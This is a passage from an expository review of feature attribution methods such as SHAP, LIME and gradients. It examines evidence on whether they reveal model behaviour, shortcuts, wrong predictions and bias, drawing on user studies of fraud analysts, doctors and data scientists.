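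This is compatible with the theorem, because a plot of many explanations can show things that a single explanation can't. The two income models are simple additive models, so SHAP values for many different incomes would trace out a curve that rises around 60,000 for one model and falls there for the other. A single applicant's attribution is only one point on the curve, so it doesn't show whether the curve is rising or falling.

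Bilodeau and colleagues also study an average case to show that failures aren't limited to rare models. They explain the output at x = 1 for models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. If the background values average zero and their nth powers average between 0.5 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for 25% to 50% of the models.

For example, take the model x² − x and a background consisting of −0.8 and 0.8. At x = 1 the output is 0 and the slope is +1. The background outputs are 1.44 and −0.16, which average 0.64, so the attribution is −0.64, even though the output is rising. If the coefficient of x² alone varies, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope for 31% of models. Always answering "falling", regardless of the attribution, would also be wrong about 31% of the time.

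Yet the attribution in this example equals 0.36a − 1, so a user who knew the formula could solve for a and always get the slope right. Reading only the sign loses this information. With the richer models in the main theorem, no way of reading a single attribution would help.

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested ordinarily trained networks on eight datasets, of which five were tables, including credit approvals and wines, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test inputs per network. One task was to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would give the higher output. The other was to decide whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. The researchers established the right answers by moving one feature at a time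 up to 10% of its range in either direction and recording the outputs of 20 altered copies of the input.

SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets but no better on others. On images, all the methods performed about as well as guessing. The results were similar for neighbourhoods from 1% to 50% of a feature's range.

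These experiments are good evidence against the usual readings, but they don't show that the attributions contain no information. Bilodeau and colleagues chose a direction by checking whether the attribution exceeded a threshold. Even for a linear model, the sign of a SHAP value gives the right direction only when the feature is above its average, so SHAP was likely to do badly whatever the networks had learned. The version of LIME they tested used copies of the input with slight random noise, whereas the public package uses wide bins by default, so that version's successes may not carry over to the package. The image results concern single pixels, which seldom matter much alone, so they are weak evidence about explanations that score whole patches.

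Cheon and colleagues tested attributions as advice more directly, and LIME's lists helped refused applicants even less often than SHAP's. This is compatible with LIME's better results in some of Bilodeau and colleagues' tables, because an applicant needs a change large enough to cross the approval threshold, and a method that correctly describes small changes may be wrong about large ones. Advice also has to reverse at inputs where the helpful direction of change switches. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Fokkema and colleagues that methods whose attributions vary continuously can fail near such points.

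### Asking the model directly

A user with a precise question can often answer it by changing the input and running the model again. In the regression tree, setting feature 1 to 0 changes the output from 1 to 1.5, while setting feature 2 to 0 leaves it at 1, which is the opposite of what the SHAP values suggest.

A numerical feature has too many possible values to try them all, but a limit on the model's steepness makes a sample sufficient. Suppose the slope never exceeds L, and the user wants to know whether moving the feature by up to δ can raise the output by at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying n random values in that range and answering "yes" if any of them raises the output. The test never gives a false alarm when the feature has no effect, and it detects a real effect with probability

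$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n$$

With a maximum slope of 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of finding the effect, and five queries find it 92% of the time. These figures assume the output doesn't peak at the edge of the range. If it does, the chance per query halves to 20%, and it takes 11 queries to have a 90% chance of finding the effect.

An effect that depends on several features at once is much harder to detect. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a watermark that covers ten pixels of an X-ray, where the effect may appear only if all ten change together. The chance that a single query changes all ten is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about one in ten thousand, so a 90% chance of seeing the effect requires roughly 20,000 queries.

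Testing the features of tabular data one at a time takes few queries. Trying ten values for each of 30 features takes 300, far fewer than Kernel SHAP makes by default. But these tests can miss features that matter only in combination, and like interventional SHAP, they can create impossible inputs.

The limit on how steeply the model's output can change is harder to find. Users of a black box rarely know it, and decision trees have none because their outputs change in jumps. A few random queries could easily miss a narrow range of helpful values, such as the one for credit use in Cheon and colleagues' data.

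Direct querying also depends on knowing what to test. A doctor who has never considered that a hospital's watermark might influence the model won't test it, but a list of attributions might suggest it. However, an important feature can get an attribution of zero, so anyone who uses SHAP to choose what to test should also try some features from the bottom of the list.

### Explaining regions instead of single inputs

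The regression tree misleads SHAP because the model follows different rules in different places. *Regional Explanations*, by Salim Amoukou and Nicolas Brunel, shows that this problem is common to models made of several linear pieces, a class that includes many neural networks. One of its examples has six independent features between −1 and 1:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x_1+x_2 & \text{if } x_6\le 0\\ x_3+x_4 & \text{if } x_6>0\end{cases}$$

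For an input with a negative sixth feature, the third and fourth features have no effect on the output. SHAP still gives the third feature an attribution of 0.25x₃, because in half of the orders it is added before the sixth, when the output could still depend on it. The first feature gets 0.75x₁. If the first feature is 0.2 and the third is 0.8, their attributions are 0.15 and 0.20, so a feature with no effect on this output ranks above one that affects it. Correlation between features doesn't cause this, and more samples wouldn't fix it.

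Amoukou and Brunel propose R-LOCO, a method that groups inputs the model treats alike and explains each group. It trains one model on all the features, then another for each feature with that feature left out. For every row of data, it records how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature. It then clusters the rows by these losses, so that rows that depend on the same features end up together even if their values differ. A new input joins the nearest cluster, and its explanation is that cluster's average losses. R-LOCO needs only a fixed table of inputs and outputs, so it also works when nobody can query the original model.

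Amoukou and Brunel compared the methods on three artificial models by checking how many of the locally active features appeared at the top of each explanation.

| Model | R-LOCO | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces, as above | 97% | 53% | 41% |
| Curved pieces | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| Pieces with interactions | 67% | 44% | 44% |

SHAP's 41% on the linear pieces is surprisingly low. An active feature gets three times the weight of an inactive one there, so exact Shapley values should put the right features on top about 80% of the time. The comparison also leaves out the feature that switches between the pieces, which users would surely want to know about. R-LOCO's real lead on this model is therefore probably smaller than in the table, though exact Shapley values would still produce errors that R-LOCO mostly avoids.

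Real data has no list of correct features, so Amoukou and Brunel replaced the top-ranked features with zeros and measured how much the predictions worsened. R-LOCO did best on a diabetes dataset. On California house prices it did best for the top three features, and another regional method did slightly better after that. Other replacement values might have changed the ranking of the methods.

The quality of R-LOCO's explanations depends on its clusters. If a cluster lies entirely within one piece of the model, the explanation depends only on that piece. Otherwise, other pieces affect it in proportion to their share of the cluster. In Amoukou and Brunel's example of failed clustering, a model returns the second feature when the first is positive and minus the second feature when the first is negative. If the features are symmetric around zero, leaving out either one makes the best prediction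 zero, so the losses are the same on both sides and the method can't separate the two sides. Adding the signed change in the prediction to the squared loss fixes this case. Even with perfect clusters, the losses show only how much worse the predictions get without a feature, so an applicant would still have to query the model to find out which way to change that feature.

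## Finding errors: wrong signals and wrong predictions

According to the impossibility theorem, a single SHAP value may not even show whether the output rises or falls with a feature. But someone debugging a model often needs only a hint worth testing. How likely LIME and SHAP are to provide one depends on the kind of error. The model may rely on a shortcut, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, or it may get one case wrong.

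Wrong signals and wrong predictions don't always occur together. A model that recognises wolves by the snow around them still correctly identifies a wolf on snow, and a sound credit model is wrong about a careful applicant who later loses their job and defaults. An explanation can reveal that the first model relies on snow, but it can't reveal the future job loss, because LIME and SHAP only query the model and nothing in the credit model's inputs indicates what will happen to this applicant.

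### Email headers and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that separates posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of messages from online discussion groups. The classifier got 94% of the test posts right, but LIME's explanation of one prediction showed that the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Deleting the headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often.

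To find out how much this mattered, they collected 819 web pages on each subject and compared the classifier with a version trained after they removed many of the misleading words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier had the higher test accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues asked paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which classifier would do better in the real world. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants, who saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents. Each explanation contained up to six words.

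Participants were good at picking the cleaned classifier in every version. They did best with LIME explanations of documents chosen by submodular pick, which looks for a varied set of examples. A simpler method that removes words one at a time also worked well, so part of the benefit came from seeing any reasonable list of influential words.

In a second experiment, people improved the original classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten participants each saw ten explanations, each showing ten words, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each participant, without the words that person had marked. Five new participants then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of the next 50, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved more with submodular pick than with randomly chosen posts, though it improved with both. Each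 of the three rounds took a participant 3.6 minutes on average, and with submodular pick the three rounds removed about 200 words. The experiment had no group that marked words in the raw posts without explanations, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to LIME.

In the best-known test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME's explanations of these ten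 predictions.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large effect for such a small group. But every student saw the same bad classifier, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would also have lowered trust in a good one. It also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Almost half the students had thought of the snow before seeing the explanations, although they also suggested other patterns.

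Both shortcuts were unusually easy to find. Anyone can recognise snow or see that "Posting" isn't a religious word. The shortcuts were also strong, since snow separated the training photographs perfectly, and they appeared in the examples. A word that appears in 22% of posts will appear at least once in six random posts 77% of the time. For a shortcut that appears in 1% of posts, the figure is 6%. If none of the six posts contains the shortcut, nobody could find it from those six explanations, however good the explanations were.

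### Shortcuts that nobody has pointed out

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-rays. They tested gradient-based attributions, not LIME or SHAP, so their results are only indirect evidence about those two methods.

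They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three shortcuts to a single class of training images: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They classed the model as reliant if this moved more than 85% of the images to the shortcut's class, and as normal if none of the three shortcuts moved more than 10%. They then compared attribution maps, which show how much each pixel affected the prediction, using a score of how similar two images look. The score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for two random ones.

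Three measures cover different situations.

- **Known shortcut:** When the image contains the shortcut and the model relies on it, does the map resemble one that highlights only the shortcut?
- **Cause for concern:** When the image doesn't contain the shortcut, does the reliant model's map look different from a normal model's map? If not, the user gets no warning.
- **False alarm:** When the image contains the shortcut but the model ignores it, does the map highlight the shortcut anyway?

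The attributions highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they also did so for models that did not use it. The table shows how similar each attribution map was to a map of the tag alone, given as a range over four gradient methods.

| Images | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
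| Dog photographs | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the score was 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the model that ignored it. A user who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which model they had. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when it was in the image.

The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal reliance on a tag or stripe that isn't in the image. Yet for three of the four methods, the maps of the reliant and normal models had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 in the tag experiments, which is mostly weak by the paper's rule of thumb. So the maps did differ, but an engineer with only one model has no normal model to compare it with and couldn't tell which differences matter.

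The paper also reports a study in which 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some were told about possible shortcuts. Each participant saw predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad produces attribution maps. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as "tag". Influence functions list the training images that most affected the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

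| Explanation | Normal model, people not told | Shortcut model, people not told | Shortcut model, people told |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who didn't know about the shortcut never clearly rejected the model that used it, and even among those who did know, only the TCAV group did. Still, SmoothGrad lowered the median for the shortcut model from 4 to 3 without lowering it for the normal one, so the maps seem to have raised some doubt. That may be enough if it leads to further tests, but it is a much weaker effect than the husky study suggests.

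Adebayo and colleagues recommend that people who already suspect a visible shortcut take an image that contains it and explain the model's output for the class linked to that shortcut. Because of the false alarms, the user should also remove the shortcut from the image and check whether the prediction changes.

### Shortcut tests that include LIME and SHAP

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) had earlier tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They pasted birds onto pictures of sky and dogs onto pictures of a bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell them apart. The network matched 97% of empty backgrounds to the right animal, so it had learned the shortcut. When they compared the attribution maps with a map of the background alone, LIME scored 0.59 and Kernel SHAP 0.58 on the same kind of similarity scale, while the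 best method scored 0.70. A more lenient comparison, which allowed some parts of the background to matter more than others, gave LIME 0.88 and Kernel SHAP 0.78, the lowest of the 15.

The paper takes these scores as evidence that the methods can identify this shortcut. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dispute the standard behind these scores. They trained a model on the same data and found that it was highly accurate when given either the background alone or the animal alone. An attribution to the dog may therefore be correct, and a method that highlights only the background may be missing the animal's contribution.

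Zhou and colleagues, who include LIME's co-creator Marco Tulio Ribeiro, designed their own test, which forces the model to use the shortcut. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned each one a label by coin toss, so the species no longer predicted the label. They then altered only the images with a positive label, by adding a watermark, blur or noise or by changing the brightness or hue. A model that ignored the alteration would be right about half the time, so a model that is right 95% of the time must be using it. They trained 100 such models and kept the 70% that passed this mark.

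A perfect explanation would put all the attribution inside the altered region. None of the five methods (LIME, SHAP and three gradient-based ones) did so consistently. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution inside a region that covered 40% of the image on average. A pixel inside the region therefore received about three times as much attribution as one outside it. This is a real signal, but its strength depended heavily on the type of alteration.

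This standard is stricter than a user needs, because a watermark that covers 1% of an image and receives 30% of the attribution will stand out even though the other 70% is in the wrong place. Other results from the same experiments are more worrying for someone looking for shortcuts.

- **Visibility:** SHAP found obvious watermarks more reliably than faint ones, although people need the most help with the faint ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that LIME may miss faint alterations if the algorithm that divides the image into patches ignores them.
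- **Absence:** The methods often found a watermark better when it was there than when its absence caused a negative prediction. LIME can hide a watermark and record how the output changes, but it can't draw one where there is none.
- **Training:** As a model becomes more accurate, it must rely more on the alteration, so the attribution to that region should rise. It rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks.

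Zhou and colleagues also tried labels that partly matched the species. Suppose the bird alone allows 80% accuracy, the watermark alone allows 100%, and guessing gives 50%. Shapley's rule for dividing the accuracy gives the watermark the average of what it adds to nothing and what it adds to the bird:

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-0.8)\bigr]=0.35$$

The bird gets 0.15, so the watermark's share is 70%. SHAP's attributions followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other alterations. The mismatch may not be an error, because SHAP divides the model's output for one image, not its accuracy over many images.

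One recommended check is a dry run before anyone analyses the real model. The developer trains a model that has to use a known feature, applies the explanation method and checks that the feature appears in the explanation. A dry run can show that a method misses a certain kind of shortcut, such as a change of hue, but it can't test for kinds the developer hasn't thought of.

### Information that people can't see

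Explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut that people fail to notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the human reader with a second classifier. They trained 100 models with a shortcut and 100 without. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models in each group to recognise which came from models with the shortcut, and tested it on explanations from the remaining models. If the classifier does no better than chance, the explanations probably contain no usable evidence of the shortcut.

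The images were simple computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the shortcut. The attribution maps came from integrated gradients, so this study didn't test LIME or SHAP either. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes. On three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time, even for images without the shortcut from a class never linked to it. Cardozo and colleagues say these maps show no obvious sign that a person could use.

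This answers part of the 2022 paper's argument. The maps of the two kinds of model differ systematically, so an explanation can contain traces of a shortcut even when people can't find it. But the classifier had an advantage that no engineer has, because it learned from 140 models labelled by whether they used that shortcut. It may also have recognised a general difference in texture between the maps of models that solved an easy task and those that solved a harder one. That could warn an engineer of a problem, but it wouldn't show what the shortcut was.

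Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores. In one of their experiments, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-shortcut measure, almost as high as the ideal map's 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated that two random images score close to zero, so the scale seems to depend heavily on the images. A score such as 0.65 is therefore hard to interpret without a random baseline from the same data.

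### Why a wrong prediction is harder to spot

If two loan applicants fill in identical forms, they get the same score and, apart from sampling noise, the same explanation. If one repays and the other defaults, the explanation can't have shown which prediction was wrong. It can help only if the reader knows something that isn't in the model's input, for example that a listed income is a typing error or that a symptom has a harmless cause.

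A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can do harm by giving the user reasons to accept the prediction. For this reason, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, count explanations of incorrect predictions as potentially misleading, especially for users who are not alert to possible errors.

An experiment by Adebayo and colleagues illustrates how little an attribution reveals about whether a training label is correct. They gave 10% of the training images of birds and dogs the wrong label, then compared an image's attribution map from a model trained on its correct label with the map from a model trained on the wrong one. The two maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, so a user could hardly tell from them which images were mislabelled.

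The same researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for recognising dog breeds. The participants saw photographs, the model's predictions and gradient-based attributions. They firmly rejected models with mislabelled training data or damaged weights, but said this was because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely because of the attributions. Opinion was more divided on models that relied on the background, which received median ratings of 2 or 3 out of 5. Most people noticed that the attributions weren't where they expected, yet some still recommended the model. The researchers note that people might rely less on the predicted labels in a task where they can't judge the answer themselves.

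The original LIME paper used a simulation to test whether explanations help users spot individual predictions that depend on untrustworthy words, which are not necessarily wrong predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random 25% of the words in book and DVD reviews as untrustworthy. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if deleting all the marked words from the review changed it. The simulated user saw only the explanation. With LIME, the user removed the marked words from the surrogate's weighted sum and distrusted the prediction if the surrogate's answer changed. LIME led to better judgments than three other methods for all four kinds of black box, on both sets of reviews.

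The comparison put two of these methods at a disadvantage. They don't give each word a weight, so the simulated user distrusted a prediction if even one marked word appeared in the explanation. Ten random words include no marked words only about 6% of the time, so a user with random explanations would distrust nearly every prediction. The simulation also never checked whether a prediction was right. A review can be misclassified because of reasonable words, and the simulated user would have trusted that prediction. The result supports LIME as a way to find predictions that depend on words the user already distrusts, which is closer to finding shortcuts than to finding wrong predictions.

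### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Studies with professionals can measure whether explanations improve decisions if they separate the explanation's effect from that of the model's score. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) did this in *How can I choose an explainer?* with three fraud analysts who reviewed real online purchases. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's fraud score, or the data and score with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models.

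The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. The model's score made them faster but much less accurate. Adding an explanation recovered some of the lost accuracy, but with all three methods the analysts were still less accurate than with the data alone. A study without the data-only condition would have reported the explanations as a success.

The kind of purchases analysts review may help explain the score's harmful effect. The company's model approves low-risk purchases automatically and rejects high-risk ones, so analysts mostly see the cases in between, where the model's prediction is uncertain. An analyst may stop investigating because of the score, even if it provides little information about these cases.

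*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. The first study had used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate purchases, although the actual fraud rate among reviewed purchases was 15%. This difference can change which analyst or method looks best. Suppose one analyst catches 80% of fraud but blocks 30% of legitimate purchases, and another catches 50% and blocks only 5%. The first is more accurate when the numbers are equal (75% against 72.5%), but the second is more accurate when 15% of purchases are fraudulent (88% against 71.5%).

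Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{blocked, legitimate}}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v+\sum_{\text{approved, fraudulent}}\alpha\,v}{\sum_{\text{all legitimate}}(1+\lambda)\,v}$$

Here v is the value of a purchase, and β is the chance that a wrongly blocked customer gives up on it. The customer's expected future business is worth λ times the purchase, and δ is the chance that the block loses that too. Each dollar of approved fraud costs α dollars. If β is 0.5, α is 3, λ is zero and legitimate purchases total $20,000, an analyst who approves one fraudulent purchase of $1,000 loses 15% of the possible revenue. A second analyst who blocks three legitimate purchases of $20 each loses 0.15%, a hundredth as much, despite making three times as many mistakes.

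The new study let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work, and used 500 purchases per condition instead of 200 or 300. It also added random and irrelevant explanations as placebos. If analysts do equally well with these, the benefit of explanations doesn't come from their information about the model.

With these changes, the researchers found no evidence that LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter improved decisions beyond what the other information allowed. This is better evidence than the first study provided, though it comes from the same few analysts and a single company. Including more purchases makes the results for these analysts more precise, but doesn't show how other analysts would respond.

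The analysts in the first study liked LIME least, probably because its explanations varied so little from case to case. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), a follow-up that uses simulated users, also found that LIME tended to list the same feature repeatedly. An explanation that names the same feature for nearly every purchase can't help anyone distinguish fraudulent purchases from legitimate ones, even if it is correct, though it might help a developer see what the model relies on in general. For fraudulent purchases in the follow-up, LIME's features also matched the ones analysts considered important slightly less well than SHAP's did, but the difference was within the margin of error.

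### Data scientists and doctors

Data scientists are better placed than fraud analysts to question an explanation, but many don't. Bove and colleagues cite 2020 work by Kaur and colleagues as evidence that practitioners often overlook whether an explanation is faithful and may choose a method because it is popular. Similarly, in the survey on disagreement between methods, few people had a way of choosing between them that depended on the model. A developer who assumes that a popular method is right has little reason to run the tests that would expose a false alarm.

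People's confidence in their decisions is a poor substitute for measuring their performance. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite two studies in which confidence didn't match performance, and another in which explanations led people to trust a biased model. They also cite evidence that how well people can predict a model's output from an explanation, a common test in the research, doesn't predict how well they do on the real task.

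In one study, five anesthesiologists used recorded data from operations to judge whether a patient was about to run low on oxygen, and they did better with a SHAP-based warning system than without it. But the system gave them both a risk prediction and a SHAP explanation, and no condition provided the prediction alone. As Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, the study therefore provides no evidence that SHAP contributed to the improvement. The fraud studies suggest that a comparison with the prediction alone can matter a great deal.

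Guidance for clinical researchers still recommends SHAP and LIME. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) say SHAP is often considered the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions. They make a reasonable case for using it to check models, citing a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific marks on chest X-rays. A doctor who saw such a mark at the top of several explanations would have good reason to suspect the model.

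Their worked example is less useful for judging one patient. It explains a random forest's prediction of heart disease for a patient whose type of chest pain lowered the predicted risk by 0.15, while the slope of one segment of the heart trace raised it by 0.14. All the attributions add up to −0.19, which the paper describes as a risk about 36% lower than the average patient's. Both numbers are correct, since the predicted risk is 19 percentage points below an average of about 53%, but a busy reader could easily confuse them. Neither number shows whether this patient has heart disease. To judge that, a doctor would need evidence from outside the model, such as a test result that was not among its inputs.

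Padmanabhan and colleagues also warn that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients near the boundary between two predictions. Those are often the patients for whom a doctor most wants a second opinion.

### Turning attributions into prose

Most people find lists of numbers hard to read, so some researchers have language models rewrite them as stories. A forecast of a household's electricity use might come with the attributions "lag_1: +0.23, weekofyear: −0.15, holiday_count: +0.08". A language model can turn these into a sentence such as "Last week's high consumption raised the forecast, the season lowered it, and a coming holiday raised it slightly." Participants in earlier user studies found such stories convincing and useful, so it is important to know how much the stories depend on the attributions.

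*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 660 texts about electricity forecasts. The study varied the forecasting model, the language model, the instructions, and whether the language model received SHAP values, LIME values or no attributions. The language model always received the forecast, the input values and figures for the forecasting model's accuracy. Two language models then scored the texts from 1 to 5.

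| Attributions supplied | Accuracy | Relevance to lay readers | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

The attributions made a significant difference only to relevance for experts, and that difference was small. The choice of language model to write the text had a much larger effect, with average scores ranging from 3.90 for Llama-3-8B to 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two judges, so its higher score may partly reflect a bias toward its own style.

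Lukassen and colleagues conclude that attributions add only modest value to such texts. By these scores, a language model can explain a forecast almost as well without knowing how the forecasting model used its inputs, which is more troubling for someone looking for errors. Electricity use is easy to reason about, so a language model without attributions can guess that cold weeks and holidays matter. The "accuracy" score doesn't detect such guesses, because it measures whether the text agrees with the information supplied. If the forecasting model had learned something absurd, a text written without attributions would probably give a sensible explanation instead.

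Explanations of bad forecasts also scored well. The texts averaged 4.38 for the best forecasting model and 4.19 for the worst, and their accuracy scores didn't differ significantly, even though the three chosen weeks included errors of about 4% for the best model and about 36% for the worst. All 660 texts describe just 12 forecasts (three weeks for each of four models) for one French household, so the exact scores may not hold elsewhere.

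No people read the texts in this study, and Lukassen and colleagues note that users may rely too heavily on confidently worded explanations. A test of whether prose helps people find errors could use the placebo from the second fraud study, giving some readers a story based on the real attributions and others a story based on scrambled ones. If both groups caught the same number of bad forecasts, the real attributions would not have helped readers find errors, however clear the writing was.

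## Finding bias: protected traits and their proxies

Looking for bias is much like looking for a shortcut, except that the suspicious feature may be a genuine predictor. Unlike a hospital's watermark, which has nothing to do with pneumonia, a postcode can help predict who will repay a loan, but it can also reveal an applicant's ethnicity. A permitted feature that carries information about a protected trait is called a proxy. Finding one in an explanation doesn't settle whether the lender should use it.

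Someone who suspects a model of bias may want to know any of three things:

- whether the model uses the protected trait itself
- whether it uses a proxy for the trait
- whether the groups get different outcomes

A lender can leave ethnicity out of its data and still refuse most members of one ethnic group because of where they live. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model favours a group through one feature and penalises it through another, so the approval rates come out equal.

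If an accurately computed interventional SHAP value for a protected trait isn't zero, the model uses that trait somewhere. A value of zero is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it, because a feature's effects can cancel out. An attribution can also show that the model uses postcode, but showing that postcode is a proxy requires comparing postcodes with group membership. An explanation of a single prediction can't measure differences in outcomes between groups, because those differences depend on all applicants.

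### A lender that looks only at postcodes

Suppose a lender approves everyone in postcode A and no one else. Two groups of applicants are equally large, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second live in A, so their approval rates are 80% and 20%, although the model ignores group membership. SHAP can still include group membership as an unused feature. The calculation for a refused applicant from the second group is as follows.

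| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Value with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value with only the postcode known | 0 | 0 |
| Value with only the group known | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Value with both known | 0 | 0 |
| **Attribution of postcode** | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| **Attribution of group** | 0 | −0.15 |

The columns differ only when the group alone is known. The conditional value is then 0.2, because the lender approves 20% of the second group. Learning the postcode lowers the expected output by 0.5 if the postcode comes first and by 0.2 if it comes after the group, an average of 0.35.

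The interventional values correctly show that the lender doesn't use group membership. The conditional values are a sign that postcode is a proxy, but a reader could easily mistake the −0.15 for proof that the lender uses group membership directly. Even so, Kumar and colleagues note that giving an unused trait a nonzero value can help expose redlining, in which a lender refuses loans to whole neighbourhoods.

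None of these attributions measures the gap in approval rates. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second lived in A, the gap would shrink from 60 percentage points to 20, but this applicant's interventional values would still be −0.5 and 0. The conditional values would change to −0.45 and −0.05, neither of which equals the gap. The attributions also don't show whether using postcode is justified, which depends on facts outside the explanation, such as whether postcode still predicts repayment once the lender knows an applicant's income.

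A trait can be related to outcomes even when its conditional value is zero. In one of Ferrara's examples, the model's only input is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the protected trait is the square of that input. If the score equals the input, one group has scores of −2 and 2 and the other has scores of −1 and 1. Both groups' scores average zero, so both versions of SHAP give the trait an attribution of zero. But if a lender approved scores above 1.5, half of one group would get a loan and nobody in the other would.

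### Comparing attributions across whole groups

Averaging attributions over each group does recover the gap in approval rates. In the postcode example, the interventional attribution of postcode is +0.5 for everyone in A and −0.5 for everyone else. It averages +0.3 in the first group and −0.3 in the second, and the difference, 0.6, equals the gap. This works for any model's average output, because each person's attributions add up to the prediction minus the same constant. With many features, the calculation divides the gap among them. Ferrara credits a 2020 workshop paper by Lundberg with this use of SHAP. The breakdown can suggest which features to investigate, though an auditor can measure the gap itself without SHAP.

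Comparing two groups' attributions one feature at a time can miss a difference in the model's outputs. Suppose each person tosses two coins, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and a model subtracts the second score from the first. People whose tosses match form one group, and everyone else forms the other. Each toss's attribution has the same distribution in both groups, but the model outputs 0 for everyone in the first group and either 1 or −1 for everyone in the second.

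Ferrara therefore compares whole lists of attributions, using a method from *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023). The method computes SHAP values for people outside the model's training data and leaves out the protected trait. A second classifier then learns to guess each person's group from these values. Its AUC on new people measures how well it tells the groups apart, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the postcode example, the AUC is 0.80. A classifier that saw only the lender's decisions would also reach 0.80, because the single attribution contains the same information as the decision.

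When a model uses more features, the attributions can reveal differences that don't appear in its predictions. Ferrara trained boosted trees on US census data and compared pairs of racial groups, some of which are shown below.

| What the model predicts | Groups | AUC from SHAP values | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and Other | 0.79 | 0.71 |
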